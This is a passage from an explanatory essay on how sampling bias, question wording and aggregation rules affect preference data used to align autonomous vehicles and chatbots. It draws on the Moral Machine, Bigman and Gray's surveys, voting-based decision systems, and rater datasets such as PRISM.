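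Bradley and colleagues observed almost this pattern in real data. In May 2021, the two large surveys, Delphi–Facebook and the Household Pulse, overestimated vaccine uptake in the American states by at least 16 and 9 points respectively. They still ranked the states fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.74 with the CDC's figures. Two months earlier, the overestimates were about as large but the rank correlations were only 0.31 and 0.26, so biased surveys can't be relied on for rankings either.

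Selection that differs between countries can create a correlation. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this for the correlation between income inequality and the preference for high-status people, and it could affect other results. In a poor country where fewer people are online, visitors to an internet game are probably less representative of society than they are in a rich country. This might explain some of the relationship between wealth and attitudes to jaywalkers.

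### How much bias it would take

Even without a benchmark, one can calculate how strong selection would have to be to overturn a result. If each choice is assumed to come from a different person, the odds of an opinion in the sample equal its odds in the population multiplied by how many times as likely its holders are to take part as other people.

Visitors spared the younger side in 74.5% of choices, or odds of 2.9 to 1. For the population to be evenly split, people who favour the young would have to be 2.9 times as likely to visit as people who favour the old. Selection that strong is possible, since men were about 2.5 times as likely to take part as women. But it would be strange if views about children and the elderly affected who visited more than gender did, so the population probably also favours the young.

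The strength of the preference for the young is much less certain. If people who favour the young were only 46% more likely to visit, the population's true share would be two thirds instead of three quarters, and a policy that needed more than two-thirds support would fail. The preference for staying on course is weaker, and a 13% difference in willingness to take part would be enough to produce the whole 53 to 47 split from a population with no preference.

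### When a small pool agrees with the Moral Machine

Suppose a developer asks 400 raters the Moral Machine's questions and gets nearly the same AMCEs. It is tempting to conclude that the pool represents the public. But the difference between the two results is

pool − Moral Machine = (pool − population) − (Moral Machine − population),

and any bias that the two share cancels out. They could easily share a good deal. The InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were mostly young and well educated, and so were the Moral Machine's visitors. Both groups also consist of people who sit at a screen and answer questions by choice. If the public would spare the young in 65% of choices, a pool at 74% and the Moral Machine at 74.5% would agree almost perfectly, and both would be about nine points too high.

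Agreement of this kind still suggests that another pool of the same sort of people would give similar answers. If the small pool and the Moral Machine disagree by more than sampling error and differences in the questions can explain, at least one of them doesn't match the population, but the comparison can't show which. The Moral Machine's size is no reason to assume that the mismatch is in the small pool.

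A much smaller survey that selected people better would be a better benchmark. Four hundred randomly drawn adults give a margin of error of about five points, and in the worked example they would be worth more than five times as much as the 448,125 volunteers. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. For some car dilemmas there are quasi-representative American and British samples, which match their countries on a few traits. Developers can similarly build quota panels or weight their raters, but all of these approaches can still be skewed by who within each group agrees to take part. Random samples also lose some of their quality when people refuse to answer. Axios–Ipsos recruited from random addresses, lent tablets to people without internet access and weighted its results on seven characteristics, but in May 2021 its estimate was still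 four points too high.

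## How the form of the question changes the answer

If every adult in a country used the Moral Machine, there would be no sampling error or selection bias, but the results would still depend on how the website asked its questions. The site forced visitors to choose, so someone who thought a car should ignore gender still had to pick somebody. Most research on car dilemmas also uses forced choices, according to *How does the method change what we measure*, so agreement between those studies can't show how the form of the question affects the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested that effect by giving some people a third option.

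### The same questions with and without a third option

Bigman and Gray recruited 3,003 people through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants. They matched one sample to the American population and one to the British on age, gender and ethnicity. They loosened the age quota after a few days, which left too few Americans over 58. After they excluded a few empty responses and 647 people who had failed attention checks, 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons remained.

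They randomly assigned 1,129 of these people to a forced choice. The questions covered eight of the Moral Machine's nine attributes, one at a time, leaving out species. For age, people decided whether to program self-driving cars to kill elderly people and save children, or the reverse. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

The table shows three of the eight attributes. The figures for age and number come from Bigman and Gray's supplement, as reported in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024). The Moral Machine column shows AMCEs converted into shares of choices.

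| Attribute | Moral Machine | Forced choice | Third option allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 75.5% larger group | 99.6% larger group | 60.0% larger group, 39.7% equal |
| Age | 74.5% young | 96.1% young | 22.2% young, 77.3% equal |
| Gender | 56% women | 87.7% women | At most 2.1% women, 97.9% equal |

### What a thousand people reproduced

Bigman and Gray found that their forced-choice results closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. This is good evidence that about a thousand people are enough to find the direction of such preferences. They balanced their samples on gender and roughly on age, so the Moral Machine's excess of young men can't explain why the directions agree. But participants in both studies chose to answer questions online, and samples of Americans and Britons can't confirm a result for the whole world.

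Respondents chose to save women in 87.7% of forced choices in the smaller study but only 56% on the Moral Machine. A reward model trained on the smaller study's split would learn a reward gap of 1.96 in favour of women, about eight times the 0.24 it would learn from the Moral Machine's.

This is probably because the two sides of the Moral Machine's gender dilemmas also differed in other ways, so a visitor with a slight preference for saving women could choose based on one of those differences instead. In Bigman and Gray's question, the two sides differed only in gender, so even a slight preference determined the answer. Their figure measures how many people have any preference for saving women, while the Moral Machine's measures how often gender changes the choice.

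### People who would rather not choose

Random assignment makes the two halves of Bigman and Gray's sample alike on average, so one can estimate whom people who want equal treatment would save if forced to choose. Suppose the 22.2% who chose the young when equality was available would also do so under a forced choice. The remaining 73.9 points of the forced result must then come from the 77.3% who wanted equal treatment, so about 96% of them would save the young if forced to choose. On gender, nearly nine in ten of those who wanted equal treatment would save the woman. If they had picked at random, the forced results would have been about 61% for the young and close to 50% for women.

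A forced choice measures a real lean that people act on when they can't avoid choosing. But almost nobody in this study wanted a car to act on the lean towards women. Bigman and Gray illustrated the problem with race, which the Moral Machine left out. Forcing people to choose between black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but it would not show that they want cars to act on it. Collecting more forced answers would make the 87.7% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 97.9%.

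The preference for saving more people held up much better, since 60% still chose it when they could have asked for equal treatment. In another of Bigman and Gray's studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, and the other also considered personal features, such as age, gender and status. The first car got 89.9% of the votes. But the second car considered all the personal features together, so people who wanted cars to favour children but ignore the other personal features had no option that matched their view.

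### The reply from the Moral Machine's researchers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, agreed that the way researchers measure preferences can affect what they find, but argued that the two teams had asked different questions. Bigman and Gray asked for a general policy on each attribute separately, whereas the Moral Machine set attributes against each other to estimate how much weight people gave each one. Awad and colleagues added that Moral Machine visitors who thought age should not count could have ignored it and decided each case on its other features. If millions had done so, the survey would have found no preference on age.

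This shows that age influenced visitors' choices, but not that the visitors would want age to influence a car's choices. Someone who thinks cars should ignore age may still use it to break a tie between two pictures.

Awad and colleagues' objection to the wording is stronger. The first two options mentioned killing but "treat equally" did not, and they pointed out that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill" both groups. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a follow-up with 843 Americans, where the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%. But support for equal treatment fell from 77.3% to 61.1% on age and from 39.7% to 17.9% on number, and 53.1% now wanted to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. The follow-up used a different panel and included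 no Britons, so the wording may not explain all of the change.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after the 13 dilemmas. The page had a slider for each of the nine attributes. One, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, and 585,531 visitors moved at least one.

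On the slider, most visitors kept a clear preference about species, number, age and obeying the law, and the midpoint was not the most common position. Visitors chose the midpoint most often for gender, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers, all of which had shown weak preferences in the main results. Status was the exception, because visitors' choices had favoured high-status people but on the slider they mostly asked for equal treatment.

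The result for status shows that an AMCE does not measure whether people endorse a preference. The AMCEs for status and for obeying the law are both 0.35, yet visitors withdrew only the preference about status when they could state their preferences directly.

The sliders probably understate the wish for equality. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may not have wanted to contradict the choices they had just made, and a slider that starts at those choices makes it easy to leave them unchanged. That may be why the sliders gave different results on age from Bigman and Gray's surveys.

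Bigman and Gray's method is better for finding out whether people think a car may consider gender or status at all, because its respondents know that they are setting a rule. Of the two, only the Moral Machine's method can show what people want when two acceptable considerations conflict, such as when a larger group is jaywalking and a smaller one is crossing legally. But Awad and colleagues also suggest that people's preferences on these questions may be fragmented and not yet settled, in which case there may be no single figure for a rater pool to match.

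### What people mean by equal treatment

People who agree that a car should treat two victims equally may still disagree about what it should do. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. It could pick one of them at random or stay on course and kill the woman. Neither rule takes gender into account, but only the first gives both people the same chance of survival.

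Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality in such cases, a term the paper takes from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to gender if gender has no influence on it. This rules out choosing by gender but doesn't determine who should die, so a programmer also needs a decision rule.

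In one study, 102 people each judged three dilemmas (a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman) in three versions. The third, impartial option was to do nothing in one version, to choose at random in another, and to alternate between the two kinds of victim in the last. People chose this option 76% of the time when it meant doing nothing, 67% when it meant choosing at random, and 61% when it meant alternating.

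Inaction was the most popular rule even though staying on course was the weakest of the Moral Machine's nine preferences. The two findings are compatible if people rarely let inaction outweigh other considerations but accept it as a default once they have set those aside. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of the debate, cites a similar finding that respondents wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake whether or not this produced the best outcome.

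Support for impartiality also varied by dilemma, from 90% for gender and 74% for status to 41% for age. Most people therefore did not support impartiality on age, whereas 77.3% and 61.1% had wanted equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's two surveys. With 102 people, the margin of error is at most about ten percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the change. Paulo and colleagues think the answers may have changed because they spelled out a rule, while the earlier surveys left "equally" vague. Some people may like the idea of equal treatment but reject every specific way of carrying it out.

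The vagueness of "equal treatment" also affects the results on the number of lives saved. If equal treatment means a random choice, the car will save the smaller group about half the time. Only 0.3% of people in Bigman and Gray's first survey wanted to save the smaller group, so the 39.7% who chose equal treatment may well not have meant a random choice.

### Viewpoint and time to think

Answers also depend on the situation in which people give them. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, kept the forced choice but varied how long people had to answer and whom they imagined being. In the first of their six online studies, 609 Americans decided whether a car should kill a pedestrian or its only passenger. Each imagined being the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer, and had either five or thirty seconds to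 answer.

People given five seconds to decide sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for people given thirty. The rate was 22.8% among people who imagined being the pedestrian, 32.4% among those who imagined being the passenger, and 30.7% among observers.

The gap between fast and slow answers may be partly an artefact of which participants were excluded. Frank and colleagues dropped people in the five-second group who took longer than about seven seconds and people in the thirty-second group who took less than that, which removed a quarter of the original sample. Their laboratory study in Denmark avoided the problem by enforcing the time limits and keeping all 128 participants, who judged 84 dilemmas each. Averaged over the three viewpoints, participants sacrificed the pedestrians in 42% of dilemmas under time pressure and 50% without it. Viewpoint mattered more,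 as participants sacrificed the pedestrians in 56% of dilemmas when they imagined being a passenger and 38% when they imagined being a pedestrian.

Time to think can change which side has the majority. In an online study of a dilemma with two passengers and one pedestrian, people imagining themselves as the pedestrian chose to sacrifice the pedestrian 4.3% of the time when rushed and 60.0% when not. Each group had only about 50 people, so these figures are rough, but they were similar when one passenger was a child (11.5% and 56.6%).

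An unclear picture seems to have reversed another result. When Frank and colleagues showed a pedestrian crossing at a red light, respondents became less willing to sacrifice that pedestrian, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They concluded that people had probably thought the light was for the car. In the laboratory study, they redrew the scene with separate lights for the car and the pedestrian, and jaywalking then multiplied the odds that respondents would sacrifice the pedestrian by 3.6. Showing the original picture to more people would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

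### Errors that remain at any pool size

The Moral Machine also measured the choice between pedestrians and passengers, so the effect of the question's form on that choice can be compared with the differences between demographic groups and countries. The table gives each difference in percentage points.

| What differs | Effect on the share of choices that spare pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Religiosity, by one standard deviation | 6 points |
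| Country, from lowest to highest | About 10 points |
| Time to answer | 15 points online, 8 in the laboratory |
| Imagined viewpoint, passenger or pedestrian | 10 points online, 19 in the laboratory |

The way people answer can evidently matter as much as which country they live in, but the comparison is rough because Frank and colleagues used different dilemmas and deliberately sharp contrasts. Demographic effects also weren't always small in their data. Gender mattered about as much as viewpoint in the first online study, though it made no significant difference in the laboratory.

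Adding a third option changes the answers far more than the respondent's country or gender does. It cut the share choosing to save the young by 74 points, while the most extreme countries in the Moral Machine data differ by about 16 points on age. On gender, it cut the share choosing to save women by at least 85 points, while male and female respondents differ by six points.

Missing options, loaded phrases, misleading pictures and rushed answers affect everyone who takes part, so neither recruiting a more representative pool nor adding raters, even up to a full census, can correct for them.

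A developer can detect such an error with a small pool by varying the question, but can't detect it with a survey of millions that uses a single wording. If 400 raters are split at random between two wordings, a 16-point difference, as large as the one between Bigman and Gray's two surveys on age, would be more than three standard errors.

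## From individual answers to one decision

Well-chosen raters will disagree even when the questions are well worded, but a car with failed brakes can take only one action. Developers therefore need a rule for combining the answers, and many use some kind of average. An average can favour an option that most of the pool would reject, and adding more raters does not change that.

### A vote among models of the voters

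*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, takes four steps to turn people's answers to the Moral Machine into a rule that a car could follow.

1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers used about 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million visitors, or roughly 14 each.
2. Learn a list of weights for each visitor. The system describes every outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or doctors it affects and whether they are crossing legally. An outcome's score is β·x, which means multiplying each number by the visitor's weight for it and adding up the results. The visitor prefers x to z with probability Φ(β·x − β·z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function in a reward model. The fitted weights are the ones that make the visitor's actual choices most probable.
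3. Average the lists of weights over all visitors.
4. When a dilemma arises, score each available option with the average weights and choose the highest.

Averaging the models in advance saves time, since a car can't run 1.3 million of them in a split second. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the option with the highest average score is a winner under a wide range of voting rules. But the proof applies those rules to the averaged model, and the voters themselves might have chosen differently.

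In an invented example, three voters choose between saving two adults and saving one child. Each voter has two weights, one for the number of people saved and one for the number of children among them.

| | Weight per person | Extra weight per child | Score for two adults | Score for one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
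| Average | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The average weights favour the child, although two of the three voters would usually save the adults. In this model, voters choose more consistently when the gap in scores is larger. Voters 1 and 2 pick the adults 84% of the time, while Voter 3 almost always picks the child. Averaging weights therefore gives more influence to people who answer predictably. They may care more about the question, or they may follow a simpler rule.

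### How accurate the system is

The researchers tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. They defined the true winner of each dilemma as the option that won a *Borda count* of the voters' real preferences. With five options, a Borda count gives four points to a voter's first choice, three to the second, and so on down to zero. The table shows how often the learned weights led to the same winner.

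| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, five options, ten features | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters, five options, ten features | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 20 voters, three options, ten features | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 voters, five options, 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Each simulation compared the outcome with what the same 20 or 40 voters wanted. This measured how well the system had learned those voters' preferences, but not how well the voters represented anyone else, so the results don't show that 20 raters are nearly enough. The simulated voters' preferences were also easy to learn and combine, because they had exactly the form that the model assumes and their weights were scattered around one shared average, with no opposing camps.

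Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers per visitor may be too few for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out when they combine millions of these models. The hierarchical model of Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues would also help, because it uses information from other respondents to model each person.

Nobody knows the true winner for the real visitors, so the researchers could test only the averaging step. In 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the choice based on the average weights with the result of a Borda count across the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

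These figures measure how little the averaging loses, not how often the system agrees with the public. Both sides of the comparison use the same fitted models of the same volunteers, so the agreement could be 98% even if the models were poor or the volunteers were unlike everyone else. The figures do show that cases like the three-voter example are uncommon in these data, at about one in 55 two-option dilemmas, and some of those are probably near-ties.

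### Averages against majorities

The same problem affects the AMCE. It combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, so it can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. Suppose that 40% of people always spare the young, while the other 60% spare the old in 60% of cases. Then the young survive in 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64% of choices, and the AMCE is 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28 in favour of the young, even though most people lean towards the old. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, 2022) makes this point about election studies.

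A majority vote on each dilemma might favour either side, depending on whether the 60% make the same exceptions. If they all spare the old in the same dilemmas, the old win those votes 60 to 40 and the young win the rest unanimously. If each person makes exceptions in different dilemmas, the young win nearly every vote by about 64 to 36. The AMCE is 0.28 in both cases.

The share of people who lean against the average preference can be at most 1 minus the AMCE. This would happen if each of them split their own choices almost evenly and everyone else always chose the favored side. The Moral Machine's AMCE for youth is 0.49, so at most 51% of visitors could lean towards the old, which makes a majority barely possible even in theory. For gender, the AMCE is about 0.12, so up to 88% could lean against the average, and the average alone is almost no guide to what most visitors prefer. Bigman and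 Gray's forced-choice survey is more informative about gender because it counted people, most of whom chose to save women.

Finding out what most people prefer requires many answers from each person. In the example with the 40% and the 60%, if each person judged two age dilemmas in a Moral Machine session, 49.6% would spare the young both times, 28.8% would choose each side once, and 21.6% would spare the old both times. Anyone who counted people this way would conclude that sparing the young was clearly more popular. Each person would have to judge more than 20 age dilemmas before most people appeared to favour the old.

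Adding raters improves an estimate of an average more than collecting more answers from each rater. But a developer who wants to know what the majority of a pool thinks may do better with a few hundred paid raters who each judge 30 cases than with thousands of volunteers who each judge two.

### How minorities fare under averaging

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what happens to a minority when a system averages people's weights. Its model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights.

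Each list can be drawn as an arrow. Of two options, a group prefers the one further along its arrow. If the difference between the options is equally likely to point in any direction, the share of dilemmas on which two groups disagree equals the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. Groups whose arrows are at right angles therefore disagree on half of all dilemmas.

The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The share of disputes that the minority wins is

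(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority).

If a 20% minority's arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average arrow has a component of 0.8 along the majority's arrow and 0.2 along the minority's. It lies arctan(0.2/0.8), or about 14 degrees, from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 14/90, or 15.6%, of the disputes. The table applies the formula to other cases.

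| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree in 33% of dilemmas | In 50% | In 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | wins 8.7% of disputes | 7.0% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 25.5% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. But a majority vote on each dilemma would give the minority nothing, so averaging is unfair to minorities only compared with proportional influence.

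In a small pool, a minority's influence depends partly on chance. If a group is 20% of the population, a random pool of 40 will usually contain between 3 and 13 of its members. If the minority's and majority's arrows are at right angles, the minority would then win about 5% to 29% of disputes. A minority with no members in the pool would have no influence.

People might also misreport their preferences to shift the average. Feffer and colleagues showed that the majority can always cancel out the minority's influence this way. If the 20% minority reports an arrow at right angles to the majority's true one, the majority can tilt its own report 14.5 degrees the other way, and the average then points exactly where the majority wants. In any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such equilibrium exists if the groups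 are close in size and almost completely opposed.

This kind of strategy requires people to know roughly how large each group is and where the average lies. Contractors who compare chatbot answers rarely know either, so the strategy is probably a bigger risk for a public poll that announces its purpose than for an ordinary rater pool.

Feffer and colleagues consider two other aggregation rules. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to misreport, but in this model the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Under a *randomised dictatorship*, the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 20% gets its way 20% of the time. But the rule ignores everyone who isn't picked, and some economists cited in the paper think it leaves too much to chance, especially for important decisions. Feffer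 and colleagues suggest that communication and debate between the groups may be needed as well as a better formula.

The model is deliberately simple. Real groups are not unanimous, and developers have to infer people's weights from their choices. The researchers argue that the problems would persist in a more realistic setting, but they did not work one out. They also gave every arrow the same length, which removes differences in consistency. The voting system allows different lengths, and in the three-voter example one voter outweighed the other two because that voter's weight on children was so large. In practice, averaging could therefore give a minority less or more than its share.

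### Kidneys and food donations

Researchers have built similar systems for decisions that organisations actually have to make, using much smaller pools than the Moral Machine's. One of these systems is for kidney exchanges, which match patients who have willing but incompatible donors, so that each donor gives a kidney to another patient in the exchange.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, began by asking 100 paid online workers which facts about a patient a policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. The workers most often approved of age, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. (The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably made it more popular.)

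Another 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. These traits make eight kinds of patient, and every worker judged all 28 possible pairs. The researchers gave each kind of patient a score p such that workers would choose patient i over patient j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). The reward model uses the same formula, with p equal to e^r.

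The scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much good a transplant would do. The top-ranked patient scored 1 and the next 0.24, but that doesn't make saving the first four times as important. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to as many patients as possible. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the simulated matches hardly changed, so the pool only had to get the order right.

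The closest neighbours in the published ranking are an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily and an otherwise healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. The scores imply that workers would split about 60 to 40 between them. A random pool of 289 people would almost never reverse that order, but a random pool of 40 would reverse it about 11% of the time if it judged only that pair. A pool used to train a reward model must also estimate the size of the gap accurately.

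Tie-breaking still made a large difference to some patients. In simulations of five years of matching, the usual algorithm matched about 62% of patients of every kind. With the workers' priorities, the top-ranked patients received matches nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked ones, and the change mainly affected patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They say the workers may not represent the general population, and that whoever sets the priorities should consult medical experts, patients, donors and hospital staff.

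The food-donation pool was even smaller, but its members knew the subject. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisation receives each donation of surplus food. They recruited 23 people from its staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, and 15 completed all the individual sessions. Each participant began with 40 to 50 comparisons, from which a model of their preferences was learned. Most could later write their own scoring rules and choose between those and the learned model, and ten of the 15 chose the learned model. On 50 new comparisons, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of a participant's answers, ranging from 56% to 94%.

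For each donation, the participants' models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. A first choice earns the same points however strongly the person holds it, so someone whose model has unusually large weights can't dominate. Influence did depend on a person's role, as all but one participant thought it should. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The study included only three staff members, so each had about 15% of the votes.

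The 23 people were not a representative sample of Pittsburgh. All but one were white, and the people who eat the food were represented only by employees of the recipient organisations. The case for letting this group decide is that its members had relevant knowledge and a stake in the outcome, and a larger random sample of the city would have had less of both. When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without longer journeys. The tool showed the 12 highest-ranked organisations to a dispatcher, who made the final choice.

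### Whether public preferences should decide

Even a perfect count of people's preferences is a fact about people. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) argue in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that no such fact can show by itself what a machine ought to do. They call the mistaken step from "is" to "ought" the naturalistic fallacy. For instance, the fact that few people are honest wouldn't imply that dishonesty is ethical.

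A developer could try to fill the gap by assuming that machines ought to reflect the values people display. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker reject this premise because people often behave badly, and whole societies have condoned slavery. Their example from the Moral Machine is race. If a population valued the lives of a minority less, a car that followed the population's preferences would be less likely to spare them. The designers avoided this by leaving race out of the dilemmas, but that was their own ethical decision rather than a result of the survey.

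They also reject the defence that adding up preferences produces the most good. A utilitarian wants to maximise something valuable in itself, such as happiness, while a preference may express only prejudice.

Noothigattu and colleagues claim less for their system. Because ethicists have not agreed on principles precise enough to program, the researchers propose using society's view as an approximation. The system would apply only when the car could not avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it, and designers could add ethical principles over time. The researchers also cite an argument that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes, but this works only for mistakes that differ from person to person, not for a prejudice that most people share.

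The objection is sound, and it explains why no survey could have refuted Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. But public opinion can matter without settling the question, because a policy has to work among the people it affects. Lee and colleagues describe software for scheduling school start times in Boston that aimed to reduce racial disparities. The community resisted it because its designers had overlooked other things families needed, and the city never adopted it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker also allow for this kind of evidence, since they think whether an action satisfies an ethical principle often depends on facts about what people value and believe.

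Taking part in a decision may also make people more willing to accept it. Participants in the food-donation study trusted the algorithm they had helped to build and thought it was fair. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites this project among others as evidence that participation can build trust, but warns that repeated consultations with no visible result may tire people out. This evidence comes from people who took part, so we can't assume outsiders would feel the same. Most users of a commercial chatbot have never heard of its raters. If the pool resembles those users, the raters' answers may help a company predict what they will accept, but the answers don't give users a say in the decision.

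## What has been found in rater pools for language models

Companies publish too little about their raters to show how much people's judgements of chatbot answers vary. But researchers have built datasets that record who the raters are and how each one answered, so it is possible to check whether the pattern in the driving surveys also holds for chatbots.

### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the broadest of these datasets. Its participants were 1,500 English speakers recruited through Prolific in late 2023, who were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. They included an American and a British sample roughly matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the whole group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

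Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 then talked with chatbots. The researchers asked each to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own opening prompt, saw up to four answers from a set of 21 language models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations.

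Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities in a chatbot mattered to them. They largely agreed about factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about value alignment, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. The agreement about helpfulness may explain why the preferences of InstructGPT's raters carried over so well to new contractors.

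People from different places also preferred different models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the top ten models overlapped heavily. The topic also mattered. One model did well in controversial conversations and poorly in open-ended ones, and another did the reverse.

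Because participants chose their own topics, a difference between two groups' ratings could come from what they asked about. Identity did predict topics to some extent. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?" People preferred different answers even in closely matched conversations like these.

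### Letting a small pool choose the model

Kirk and colleagues also used PRISM to test small pools. They drew random pools of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the American sample, found the model each pool rated highest on average, and measured how much the whole sample liked that model. They did the same for the British sample.

Smaller pools were more likely to pick a model that the whole sample liked less. For Americans as a whole, pools of 100 men chose worse than pools of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Pools of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the whole sample than representative pools of the same size, but worse for non-white Americans. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that leaving out minorities improved the choice of model.

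No model suited most people, so no pool of raters could have found one. The most popular model in the American sample won 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The experiment measures only sampling error, because the pools came from the same volunteers who stood in for the population. It may also overstate how well the larger pools represent the population, because the American sample had only a few hundred people and a pool of 100 included a large part of it.

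### Who finds an answer toxic

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people living in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, using a five-point scale. The answers all came from the same set of 1,761, so that groups could be compared on identical material.

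The reported differences come from a single ordinal regression that included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Such regressions estimate changes in odds, so "18% less toxic" most likely means that a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than a woman's. The last column of the table converts each figure on that assumption, starting from a case in which half of the comparison group would give a rating above some point on the scale.

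| Raters | Quality rated | Reported difference | Share, if the comparison group is at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 18% lower | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 20.9% lower | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 27% higher | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 27.9% higher | 56% |
| Black, compared with white | Emotional awareness | 44% higher | 59% |
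| Black, compared with white | Sensitivity | 58% higher | 61% |
| Aged 51 to 60, compared with 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | 40.6% lower | 37% |

(The paper's abstract attaches the 27.9% to emotional awareness, but its results section gives it for sensitivity.)

On this reading, men and women differ by about five percentage points on toxicity, close to the six-point gap between male and female Moral Machine visitors on sparing women. The gaps by ethnicity and age are larger, at up to 13 points. Ali and colleagues found no significant political or ethnic differences on toxicity, so the gaps between those groups all concern other qualities. A developer therefore can't assume that a pool balanced enough for one quality is balanced enough for another.

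As in the driving data, most of the disagreement is within groups. Raters differed on about 85% of the answers, even though each answer had only about three raters. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. Across all groups, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

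Political groups can also be divided internally. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) describes a study of offensive YouTube and Twitter comments in which Republicans agreed with one another less than Democrats or independents did. A pool with only five Republicans might therefore poorly represent what Republicans think.

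The prompts in the study by Ali and colleagues were all about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering. Men and women may disagree less about ordinary answers from a commercial chatbot.

### Training on disagreement

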